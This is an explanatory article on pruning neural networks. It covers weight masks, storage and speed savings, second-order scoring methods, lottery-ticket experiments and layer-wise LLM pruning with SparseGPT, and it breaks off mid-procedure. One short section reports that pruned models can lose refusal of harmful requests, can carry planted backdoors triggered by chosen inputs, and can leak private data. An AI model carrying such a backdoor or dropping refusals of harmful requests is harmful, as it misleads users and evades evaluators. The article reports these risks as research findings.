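# Pruning deep neural networks: what it saves and what it does to accuracy, reliability and safety

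## What is pruning, and what is it meant to save?

Pruning removes weights, or larger parts, from a neural network so that the network needs less memory and computation. Researchers have worked on it since the late 1980s, at first on small networks, then on image classifiers and now on large language models. They usually start from a trained network, called the dense model, and want a smaller or faster one that does nearly the same job.

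Training a network with spare capacity and then removing the parts the task did not need worked better than training a small network from the start. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) noted that compact networks trained from the start had not yet reached competitive test scores.

### Weights, layers and tokens

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic steps. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each number in its input by a separate weight and adds up the results. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. Neurons that work in parallel on the same input form a layer, and the layer's weight matrix *W* has one row for each neuron's weights. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, write the layer as *y = Wx +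 b*, where *x* is the input list, *y* the output list and *b* a list of constants. The network applies a non-linear function between layers, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear step.

Here is the weight matrix of a layer with four inputs and four neurons:

```
 0.9  -0.1   0.7   0.4
 0.2  -0.5   0.1   0.3
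-0.8   0.6   0.5  -0.2
 0.1  -0.3   0.2   0.8
```

Ignoring *b*, the neuron in the top row gives 0.9 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.1 for the input (1, 2, 0, 1). Real matrices are far bigger. Llama 2 13B, a language model from Meta with 13 billion weights, has 40 layers, each with several matrices. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference*, the model is 5,120 numbers wide, so a square matrix of that width holds about 26 million weights.

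A language model uses such layers to predict text. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, ask which word is likely to follow "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". Blue, green and clear are good guesses, and refrigerator is a bad one. The model outputs a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. To write a reply, a program runs the text through all the layers, draws one token from these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. Each step needs the token from the step before, so the steps of one reply cannot run in parallel. The program stores intermediate results in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess earlier tokens. However, every pass uses the weights again, so a reply of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes through the same matrices.

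### Three patterns of zeros

A weight of zero adds nothing to a neuron's sum, so setting a weight to zero amounts to cutting the connection. Sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The mask is the record of which weights stay: a matrix *M* of the same shape as *W*, with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, state the task as an optimization problem:

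$$\min_{W,M} \; \mathcal{L}(W \odot M;\, D) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ ones in } M$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, *D* is a set of examples, and the loss 𝓛 measures how wrong the network is on them. Nobody solves this exactly, since even the small matrix above allows 12,870 ways of keeping eight of its sixteen weights. Practical methods instead give each weight an importance score and remove the weights with the lowest scores. The simplest score is the weight's absolute value.

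Unstructured pruning lets the zeros fall anywhere. Keeping the eight largest weights of the example gives 50% sparsity:

```
 0.9    0    0.7   0.4
  0   -0.5    0     0
-0.8   0.6   0.5    0
  0     0     0    0.8
```

Semi-structured pruning, also written N:M, fixes the number of zeros in every small group. In the 2:4 pattern, two of every four neighbouring weights must be zero. Each row of the example is one such group and keeps its two largest weights:

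```
 0.9    0    0.7    0
  0   -0.5    0    0.3
-0.8   0.6    0     0
  0   -0.3    0    0.8
```

Structured pruning removes whole units. In the example these are the two neurons with the smallest total weight:

```
 0.9  -0.1   0.7   0.4
  0     0     0     0
-0.8   0.6   0.5  -0.2
  0     0     0     0
```

Pruning can then remove the empty rows, leaving an ordinary dense matrix with two rows. The next layer loses the two columns that multiplied the removed rows' outputs. Pruning can also remove attention heads (parallel units that bring information from earlier tokens into the current one), entire layers and, in some models, experts (sub-networks of which only a few run for any given token).

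All three versions keep eight weights, but the absolute values of those weights add up to different totals: 5.2 in the unstructured version, 4.9 in the 2:4 version and 4.2 in the structured version, out of 6.7 in the original matrix. Unstructured pruning can never do worse on this measure, because it can use any mask that the stricter patterns allow.

Structured pruning has the advantage when the network runs on a chip, because it leaves a smaller network of the usual kind. Cheng and colleagues class it as the only one of the three types that speeds up a network without special hardware or software. Scattered zeros break up the regular blocks of numbers that processors handle fast. The 2:4 pattern is a compromise, and *SpenseGPT* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD and Meta as chip makers that have built it into their products. It also reports that the pattern's fixed 50% sparsity noticeably lowers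 accuracy unless the network gets a good deal of further training.

### Four quantities, and the ideal case

A "smaller" network can mean one that has fewer parameters (the weights, plus a few other trained numbers such as *b*), takes fewer bytes to store, does fewer arithmetic operations per token, or responds to the user faster. Pruning may achieve any of these without the others.

A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each takes up 16 GB. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) counts one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 16 billion operations per token. A chip has to read all the weights from memory for every token, so the time per token can't be shorter than the size of the weights divided by the chip's reading speed, called memory bandwidth. Google's TPU v5e reads about 820 GB per second and performs about 197 trillion operations per second. At those rates,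 reading the weights takes 19.5 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. Such a workload is called memory-bound because the chip spends nearly all its time fetching weights.

| Quantity | Dense model | Half the weights removed, ideal case | What the ideal case assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 4 billion | nothing further |
| Bytes stored | 16 GB | 8 GB | the file omits the zeros and needs no room to record where they were |
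| Operations per token | 16 billion | 8 billion | the program skips every multiplication by zero |
| Shortest time per token | 19.5 ms | 9.8 ms | the chip reads only the remaining weights, at full speed, and nothing else takes time |

In practice, pruning often saves less than the third column shows. A zero in an ordinary 16-bit file still takes up 16 bits, and an ordinary kernel, the low-level program that carries out the multiplication on the chip, still fetches it and multiplies by it. As a result, *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) found that zeroing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights with unstructured pruning made the file no smaller and the model hardly faster.

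If the file leaves out the zeros, it has to store the positions of the remaining weights. Tasou and colleagues describe a common format that stores a column number beside each non-zero weight. If the weights and column numbers take 16 bits each, a half-empty matrix takes up as many bytes as a full one. Positions take less space in the 2:4 pattern, because two bits are enough to place a weight within its group of four. Each group then shrinks from 64 bits to 36, and the 16 GB model shrinks to 9 GB, compared with 8 GB if the positions took no space.

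The time bound is also optimistic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same formula and lists what the formula omits, including reads of the key-value cache, the computation inside attention, and the overhead of launching and scheduling kernels. For Llama 2 13B, the cache reaches 6.7 GB on a text of 8,192 tokens, compared with 26 GB for the weights. Zeroing half of the weights doesn't shrink the cache, so even a storage format with no overhead would cut their combined size by 40%, not 50%.

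Which saving matters also depends on how many requests the chip handles at once. The chip can read the weights once for all of them, but each request adds arithmetic, until the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. How To Scale Your Model puts this point at about 240 tokens processed at once for the TPU v5e. A long prompt exceeds that by itself, because the model can process all its tokens together. Beyond this point, the wait depends on the number of operations rather than the number of bytes read.

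Pruning has two main alternatives, which engineers also combine with it. The first, quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Using 4 bits instead of 16, for example, would shrink the 8-billion-weight model to 4 GB. Quantization keeps every weight and leaves the matrices dense, so it avoids the problem with scattered zeros.

Distillation trains a small model to match the outputs of a larger one. Developers often make the small model by pruning the larger one.

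### How researchers measure the damage

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *N* tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one in twenty every time would have a perplexity of 20, and a model that was always certain and always right would have a perplexity of 1. Lower is better, but only on the same text. One copy of Llama-3.2-1B pruned to 50% sparsity in *Two For The Price Of One* (2026) has a perplexity of 13.8 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, and 19.1 on C4, a large collection of web pages.

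Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions in a fixed test that a model answers correctly. Researchers often report it as a percentage of the dense model's score, which can make a damaged model look better than it is. After 2:4 pruning with the popular method Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B scored 27.6% in von Rad and colleagues' run of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is 45% of the dense model's score, but barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Scores also depend on how answers are marked. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's text, and the same model's score on the school mathematics test GSM8K rose from 23% to 57%.

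Calibration data is used earlier, during pruning. It is a sample of text or images that a method runs through the model to compute importance scores. The sample can help because a weight's importance depends on the inputs it is usually multiplied by, as the 4-by-4 matrix shows. In the top row, 0.7 is a larger weight than 0.4, so the 2:4 version kept the 0.7 and dropped the 0.4. But for the input (1, 2, 0, 1), the 0.7 was multiplied by zero and contributed nothing, while the 0.4 contributed 0.4. The default sample for language models, according to *Pruning Weights but Not Truth* (2025), is 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, or roughly a quarter of a million tokens.

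That is very little text to represent everything a model can do. *Two For The Price Of One* reports that perplexity fell as the number of passages grew from 32 to 256, with modest gains at the end. What the passages contain seems to matter more than how many there are. Von Rad and colleagues replaced C4 with mathematics and science questions, and a pruned Llama-3.1-8B rose from 37% to 55% on GSM8K. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) argues that earlier work found the choice of text unimportant only because it averaged over many tests. (Confidence calibration is something else despite the name: it is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

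### What a good average leaves open

A pruned model can have safety problems even when its perplexity or accuracy is close to the dense model's. Its extra errors may fall mostly on particular groups. It may behave worse on unusual inputs, such as blurred photographs, or on inputs designed to fool it. It may stop refusing harmful requests. It may carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. It may also leak private material from its training data.

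Part of the problem is that newly right and newly wrong answers cancel out in the accuracy score. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models with nearly unchanged accuracy got some questions wrong that the originals had got right, and about as many right that the originals had got wrong. Singh went through 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The two scores were identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the models had got different questions right. These models were quantized, not pruned, so the rates may differ for pruning, but the same cancellation can happen with any pair of models.

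An average also weights each group by its size, so it can hide a large loss in a small group. If 2% of the test cases come from one group and accuracy on them falls by 30 points, the overall score drops by only 0.6 points, which most readers would overlook. Hooker and colleagues saw something similar in image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell from 76.68% to 75.87%, but for 170 classes the change differed significantly from the overall one. About 50 classes would pass their significance threshold by chance, so some of the 170 differences may not be real, but 170 is far more than chance would explain. Some classes gained, but the losses were larger on average than the gains.

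Ability tests do not measure other failures. A mathematics benchmark, for example, contains no requests for help with a crime, so it cannot show whether a model still refuses them. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) reports that removing layers lowered the refusal of unsafe prompts in every model family tested. Von Rad and colleagues checked whether retained ability predicts reliability across 17 pairings of a model with a compression method. Truthfulness and robustness followed ability closely. The rank correlation with ability was about 0.35 for fairness and privacy, and −0.04 for safety, which in their scoring includes refusal of misuse. With only 17 pairings, a correlation has to reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate link remains possible for fairness and privacy, but there is no sign of one for safety.

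Backdoors are even harder to catch this way, because a model with a backdoor can score exactly as well as a clean one on a test without the trigger, however many questions the test has.

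## How does a method decide which weights to remove?

Magnitude pruning uses the simplest importance score, a weight's absolute value, so it needs no data and almost no computation. It assumes that small weights matter little. A weight of 0.01 passes on only a hundredth of its input, so removing it barely changes the neuron's sum.

The assumption can fail because a weight's contribution also depends on its input, as the 4-by-4 matrix showed. The loss may also change a lot when one neuron's sum changes slightly, and hardly at all when another's changes a lot. *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) proposed a score that accounts for both effects.

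### Scoring weights by the curvature of the loss

Their score for a weight is the rise in the loss when that weight becomes zero. Measuring this directly would mean deleting each weight in turn and running the training examples through the network again every time. Le Cun and colleagues estimated it instead with a Taylor expansion, which predicts a function's value near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. If pruning changes the weights *w* by an amount δ, then

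$$\mathcal{L}(w+\delta)-\mathcal{L}(w) \;=\; g^\top\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \;+\; \text{higher-order terms}$$

Here *g* lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its entry *H*ᵢⱼ measures how the slope for weight *i* changes when weight *j* changes.

Three simplifications make the formula usable. Training has reached a minimum of the loss, so the slopes are zero and the first term vanishes. The loss is nearly quadratic around that minimum, so the higher-order terms are small. And deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion would cost alone, which amounts to ignoring every entry of *H* off the diagonal. For a weight *q* that drops from *w*_q to zero, this leaves

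$$s_q = \tfrac{1}{2}\,H_{qq}\,w_q^2$$

Magnitude pruning gives the same ranking if *H*_qq is equal for all weights, but otherwise the rankings can differ. Removing a weight of 1 with *H*_qq = 4 raises the loss by an estimated 2, while removing a weight of 0.5 with *H*_qq = 20 raises it by an estimated 2.5. Magnitude pruning would remove the smaller weight first, even though it is more important.

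Computing the diagonal of *H* takes about as much work as computing the slopes, which training already does at every step. Le Cun and colleagues tested the score on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting weights by this score raised the loss clearly less than deleting them by magnitude, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same graph. The predicted rise in the loss matched the real one for roughly the first 800 deletions, about 30% of the weights, and was too low after that. With retraining, they could remove about 1,500 weights (60%) with almost no change in results on the training or test examples.

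### Letting the other weights compensate

Optimal Brain Damage leaves the surviving weights as they are until retraining begins. In 1993 Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, introduced Optimal Brain Surgeon, which adjusts them at the moment of deletion. Among all changes δ that bring weight *q* to zero, it looks for the one that raises the loss least:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta \quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta_q = -w_q$$

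Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier λ and setting the derivative to zero gives *H*δ = −λ*e*_q, where *e*_q is a list with a 1 in position *q* and zeros elsewhere. Hence δ = −λ*H*⁻¹*e*_q, and the constraint fixes λ at *w*_q/[*H*⁻¹]_qq. The best adjustment and its cost are therefore

$$\delta = -\frac{w_q}{[H^{-1}]_{qq}}\,H^{-1}e_q, \qquad s_q = \frac{w_q^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{qq}}$$

A network with two weights is enough to show the difference. Let both weights be 1, and let

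$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad H^{-1}=\frac{1}{7}\begin{pmatrix}4&-3\\-3&4\end{pmatrix}$$

Deleting the first weight and leaving the second unchanged raises the loss by an estimated ½ × 4 × 1² = 2. Optimal Brain Surgeon also adjusts the second weight, which reduces the estimated increase to 1/(2 × 4/7) = 0.875. The full update is δ = (−1, 0.75), so the first weight falls from 1 to 0 and the second rises from 1 to 1.75.

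The repair works because the two weights have overlapping effects. Suppose they belong to a single neuron whose output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and the loss is half the average squared error. *H* then contains the averages of the inputs' products. Each input has an average square of 4, and *x*₁*x*₂ averages 3, so the inputs tend to rise and fall together. The multiple of *x*₂ that best approximates *x*₁ is 0.75*x*₂, so adding 0.75 to the second weight reverses most of the increase in loss from deleting the first. If the inputs were unrelated, the off-diagonal entries of *H* would be zero, no adjustment would help, and both methods would give a loss increase of 2. If the inputs were always identical, raising the second weight to 2 would prevent any increase in loss.

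Hassibi and Stork found large off-diagonal entries in every problem they examined, so a method that ignores them may choose the wrong weights. They trained a nine-weight network on XOR, a toy task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. Only the network pruned by Optimal Brain Surgeon could still solve the task, and it needed no retraining. From other starting points the two simpler methods sometimes chose correctly, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon did so every time. On the MONK's problems, three small benchmark tasks generated by logical rules, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy.

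This method is hard to use on large networks because *H* has one entry for every pair of weights. Le Cun and colleagues called their matrix of 6.5 million entries enormous. For a model with 8 billion weights, *H* would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, or about 128 million terabytes at 2 bytes each, against 16 GB for the model itself. The time to compute the inverse by Hassibi and Stork's method also grows with the number of training examples times the square of the number of weights, and their procedure repeats the calculation after each deletion. In *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, a 1993 follow-up, Hassibi, Stork and Wolff reduced the computation by keeping only the dominant directions of the matrix, but the exact method remained impractical for large networks. SparseGPT and Wanda, the usual methods for language models, avoid the full matrix by treating one layer at a time.

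Second-order methods also rely on a Taylor expansion, which is accurate for small changes but may be inaccurate when a method sets a large weight to zero. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey, lists small changes and an invertible *H* as basic assumptions of these methods, and recommends removing weights gradually or recomputing *H* along the way. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) found that scores from the Taylor expansion failed when it removed many weights at once, and that plain magnitude did better. Le Cun and colleagues saw the opposite in their digit network, so the theoretically better score does not always work better in practice.

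The two-weight example shows how errors build up when several weights are removed together. Optimal Brain Damage gives each weight a score of 2, so it predicts that deleting both will raise the loss by 4. The actual increase is ½ × (4 + 3 + 3 + 4) = 7.

### Pruning and retraining in rounds

*Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (Han, Tran and colleagues, 2015) brought magnitude pruning back into favour. Han and colleagues wanted image classifiers to run on phones. They trained a network normally, removed every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, and retrained the remaining weights from their existing values. Each layer's threshold was proportional to the spread of its weights, and was set lower where pruning reduced accuracy more.

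| Network | Weights before | Weights after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 61 million | 6.7 million | 42.78% | 42.77% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 10.3 million | 31.50% | 31.34% |

The error rate is the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's top prediction was wrong. Removing about nine tenths of the weights barely changed the error rate.

These figures made pruning popular, but they depend heavily on the design of the two networks. About 59 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights were in its three fully connected layers, where every neuron has a weight for every input. Han and colleagues could remove 91% of the weights in the two largest of these layers, but they had to keep between 35% and 84% of the weights in the convolutional layers, which reuse a small set of weights across the whole image and do most of the arithmetic. The number of operations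 therefore fell by a factor of 3, while the number of weights fell by a factor of 9.

Retraining after pruning let Han and colleagues remove more of AlexNet's weights without losing accuracy. They could halve the number of weights without retraining, cut it fivefold with one round of pruning and retraining, and cut it ninefold with repeated rounds. Training AlexNet took 75 hours, and retraining it took another 173 hours.

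Hassibi and Stork called it "simply wishful thinking" to expect retraining to make up for many wrong deletions. They were right about their XOR network, which had only nine weights and needed almost all of them. But AlexNet had so many spare weights that removing the wrong ones rarely mattered.

Pruning in repeated rounds helps because removing one weight can change the scores of the others, and a method that prunes in a single step relies on the old scores. In the two-weight example, deleting the first weight raises the second to 1.75. Retraining would take it to the same value, which minimizes the loss once the first weight is zero. Deleting the second weight would now increase the loss by ½ × 4 × 1.75² = 6.125, about three times its original score of 2. Because the second weight is now larger, a method that only compares magnitudes is also less likely to remove it.

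The advantage of pruning in many rounds may be smaller than Han and colleagues' results suggest. *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) continued retraining after a single pruning step for as long as it helped. A single step then did better than repeated rounds when less than about 80% of the weights were removed, particularly in convolutional networks. Repeated rounds were better when more weights were removed and for transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

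### The lottery ticket experiment

If a tenth of the weights is enough, it seems wasteful to train all of them first. However, Han and colleagues had found that a pruned network trained badly if its layers went back to random values, and others reported the same. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suspected that the problem lay in which random values the network started from. They ran the following experiment:

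1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights with the smallest magnitudes. This produces a mask.
4. Return the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train again, with the removed weights fixed at zero.

Usually they repeated steps 2 to 4, removing about 20% of the remaining weights in each round. After ten rounds a network keeps about 11% of its weights, and after fifteen about 3.5%. As a control, they kept the mask but drew new random starting values. If only the pattern of connections mattered, the network should train equally well from the original and the new starting values.

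The first test used LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When pruned to 21% of its weights and reset to its original starting values, the network reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% of its weights, it was more than 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% remained. The control, a pruned network with new starting values, began to lose accuracy with 21% of the weights left. At that size, it took 2.5 times as long to learn as the version with the original values and was half a percentage point less accurate. The gains were larger for small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where pruned networks learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full network and were up to 3.5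 percentage points more accurate.

Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same weights, matches the full network's accuracy in at most as many training steps. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket because its starting values happened to be good. They also conjectured, but did not test, that large networks are easier to train because they contain more subnetworks that could be winning tickets.

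The experiment shows that a sparse network can learn from an untrained state, and that the mask alone does not explain why. It does not save computation in training, because the mask comes from training the full network, often fifteen times or more.

### Counter-evidence

In the same year, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They took networks that existing methods had pruned, threw away the weights, and trained the same small architectures from new random values. To make the comparison fair, they trained the small networks for longer, because each pass through the data took less computation, but kept the total computation at or below what the large network had used.

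In structured pruning, keeping the original network's weights helped little. A ResNet-34 that had lost some of its convolutional filters reached 72.56% on ImageNet after pruning and fine-tuning (a short further training), and 73.03% when the same smaller network was trained from random weights. A VGG-11 with half its channels removed reached 68.62% after pruning and 71.18% from random weights. Liu and colleagues concluded that structured pruning is useful because it finds a good architecture. For instance, a designer can learn from it that the late layers of VGG-16, unlike the early ones, are far too wide for CIFAR-10. In ResNets, pruning often removed about the same share of every layer, and in those cases the resulting architecture was no better than a uniformly narrower network.

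Unstructured pruning gave a different result. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training from random weights worked about as well as fine-tuning the inherited ones up to 80% sparsity. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 60% of its convolutional weights removed reached 76.09% accuracy after fine-tuning but only 74.91% from random weights, even with the longer training. In their own comparison, Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning generally did better, most clearly on ImageNet.

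Liu and colleagues then tested winning tickets and traced the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. For a VGG-16 at 80% sparsity on CIFAR-10, the original starting values gave 92.75% accuracy and new random ones gave 92.07% when the learning rate was 0.01. At the more usual rate of 0.1, the scores were 93.74% and 93.72%. The ticket had a clear advantage only at the lower rate, where both networks scored lower than either did at 0.1.

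Frankle and Carbin had met the same problem. In VGG-19 at a learning rate of 0.1, they found no winning tickets until they added a warm-up, in which the rate rises slowly from zero. They then found tickets that kept only 1.5% of the weights. They replied to Liu and colleagues that a network pruned by 80% may still be large enough to learn from almost any starting values, so that good ones matter only when more is pruned. This is plausible for VGG-19, but it does not justify the original claim for larger networks. Even with a warm-up, Frankle and Carbin found no tickets in ResNet-18 at the usual learning rate.

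### Rewinding to an early training step

Later work supported a weaker form of the hypothesis. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) changed one step of the experiment. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training instead of from the very start, which they call rewinding. A ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed matched the full network on ImageNet when training restarted from epoch 6 of 90 (an epoch is one pass through the training data).

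*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which replaced that paper, shows that the original version fails on large networks. A pruned ResNet-50 reset to its first random values reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. With new random values it reached 73.4%, so restoring the original ones added only 0.3 points.

To find out what changes in those first epochs, Frankle and colleagues trained two copies of a pruned network from the same weights but showed them the training images in different orders. They then blended the two copies' trained weights in varying proportions. They counted the network as stable if the blends were about as accurate as the copies, which meant that the order of the images had made no important difference. At the high sparsities they tested, pruned networks reached full accuracy only if they were stable. ResNet-50 became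 stable about 5.5% of the way through training, and a small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 after 0.8%. Stability and accuracy were closely associated across several networks, but this doesn't establish that instability causes the loss of accuracy.

The same experiments help explain why earlier papers disagreed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 kept its accuracy with up to 83% of its weights removed *at random*, but ResNet-20 did so only up to 20%, so 80% sparsity is an easy test for VGG-16 and a hard one for ResNet-20.

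### Training sparse networks from scratch since 2025

Rewinding still requires training a dense network to obtain the mask. Two papers from 2025 tested whether that mask can be reused with new random initializations. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so a neuron in position 3 in one training run may have its counterpart in position 7 in the next. A mask from the first run then cuts the wrong connections in the second. Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, reordered the mask to fit the new run and obtained clearly better accuracy than with the unaltered mask, including on ImageNet. *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) instead carried over the mask and the sign of each surviving weight. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-32 initialized with these signs and otherwise random values came close to the dense network's accuracy up to about 90% sparsity.

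Another approach keeps changing the mask during training. In *When Data Is Scarce*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained language models that were sparse from the first step, removing the smallest weights at intervals and adding new ones in random places. The models trained on a limited amount of text, repeated up to 16 times. With a fixed amount of text, the loss was lowest at around 50% sparsity, and repeated text remained useful for longer than in dense training. At the best sparsity for a given amount of computation, sparse models matched dense ones with an eighth to a tenth of the training operations. That count leaves out multiplications by zero, which ordinary chips still carry out, so the saving in time and money would be much smaller.

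Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, repeated Liu and colleagues' comparison for language models. They trained an 8-billion-weight model with the design of Llama-3.1-8B on 200 billion tokens, halved it with various methods, and retrained the results on 50 billion more. They compared these with models of the same reduced design that started from random weights, one group trained on only the 50 billion retraining tokens and the other on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy over eight question-answering tests.

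| What pruning removed (method) | Random start, 50 billion tokens | Pruned, 200 + 50 billion | Random start, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 60.7% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
| Width of layers (Minitron-width) | 59.9% | 66.3% | 67.5% |
| Width of layers (FLAP) | 57.7% | 66.5% | 65.1% |
| Layers and width (Sheared LLaMA) | 58.4% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Weights in the 2:4 pattern (Wanda) | 61.5% | 66.7% | 66.2% |
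| Weights in the 2:4 pattern (SparseGPT) | 62.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% |
| Weights anywhere (Wanda) | 61.6% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Weights anywhere (SparseGPT) | 61.9% | 67.5% | 66.3% |

With 50 billion training tokens each, models that started from pruned weights always scored higher than those trained from scratch, by 4 to 9 points. This lead shrank as more weights were removed, and had almost disappeared at 81%. With 250 billion tokens each, the results were much closer. Xu and colleagues conclude that unstructured pruning keeps an advantage that more training cannot replace, while training from scratch can match structured pruning. The table fits the first conclusion but fits the second less well, because two of the four structured methods stayed ahead of the longer run from scratch, by 0.6 and 1.4 points.

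The two approaches also use different amounts of computation for the same number of tokens. Training computation grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the pruned models were full size for their first 200 billion tokens. By that measure, training a model of 4.5 billion weights from scratch on all 250 billion tokens takes about 38% less computation than training the large one, pruning it and retraining it. This matters to a developer who has to pay to train the large model, but for someone who downloads a published model, the 50-billion-token comparison is the relevant one.

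## How are large language models pruned without retraining?

Han and colleagues spent 173 hours retraining AlexNet, which had 61 million weights. OPT-175B, a language model that Meta released in 2022, has almost 3,000 times as many. At 16 bits each, its weights take up 350 GB, so just running a model of this size requires five GPUs with 80 GB of memory each (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023, *SparseGPT*).

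Retraining a model takes far more memory than running it, because the training program also stores a gradient for every weight and usually two running averages of past gradients. In *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*, Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured 13.5 GB for the weights of Llama 2 7B and 111 GB for full retraining, not counting the intermediate results of each pass. At the same ratio, OPT-175B would need about 2.9 TB.

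Han and colleagues could remove half of AlexNet's weights by magnitude without retraining, but large language models can lose far fewer weights this way. When Frantar and Alistarh removed half of OPT-175B's weights by magnitude, its perplexity on WikiText-2 rose from 8.35 to about 43,000, and the damage was noticeable once they removed more than 10%. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) point to a likely reason in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*. In models with more than about 6 billion weights, a few of the numbers that pass between layers are around 100 times larger than the rest, so a small weight that multiplies one of them can contribute more to a layer's output than a large weight elsewhere.

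### Pruning one layer at a time

SparseGPT and Wanda replace the loss of the whole model with a separate goal for each layer. After pruning, the layer's outputs on the calibration data should stay as close as possible to the original ones:

$$\min_{M,\widehat W}\;\lVert WX-(M\odot\widehat W)X\rVert^2 \quad\text{at the chosen sparsity}$$

*W* holds the original weights, and *X* has one column of inputs for each calibration token. The surviving weights in *Ŵ* may differ from their values in *W*. The program prunes the first layer, runs the calibration text through the pruned layer, feeds the output to the next layer, and repeats this through the last layer. It doesn't need gradients for the whole model, and it can load one layer at a time.

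Optimal Brain Surgeon suits this problem much better than the one it was designed for. The squared error is quadratic in the weights, so the second-order Taylor expansion is exact. Each neuron's error depends only on its own row of weights, and every row has the same matrix of second derivatives. Up to a constant factor, that matrix is *H = XX*ᵀ, which measures how the inputs vary together. In a layer with 5,120 inputs, *H* has only 26 million entries.

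An exact solution takes too much computation for large models. Once the mask is fixed, finding the best values for the remaining weights is a least-squares problem, but each row has its own mask and so needs its own matrix inverse. For a layer with *n* inputs and *n* neurons, the work grows with *n*⁴. SparseGPT cuts this to *n*³, or several thousand times less work at a width of 5,120.

### SparseGPT

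Frantar and Alistarh achieve the saving by processing the columns of *W* from left to right. To make up for a removed weight, SparseGPT adjusts only weights further to the right in the same row. All rows then have the same adjustable columns at any moment, so they can share one inverse. The procedure for a layer at 50% sparsity is:

1. Compute *XX*ᵀ from the calibration data, add a small constant to its diagonal to keep the inversion stable, and invert it.
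2. Take the next 128 columns. Give each weight *w* in column *j* the score *w*²/[*H*⁻¹]ⱼⱼ, where *H* covers only column *j* and the columns to its right. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the Optimal Brain Surgeon score.
3. Mark the half of the block's weights that have the lowest scores.
4. Go through the block one column at a time. Set each marked weight to zero and apply the Optimal Brain Surgeon adjustment to the weights on its right within the block.
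5. Apply the accumulated adjustments to all later columns, then return to step 2.

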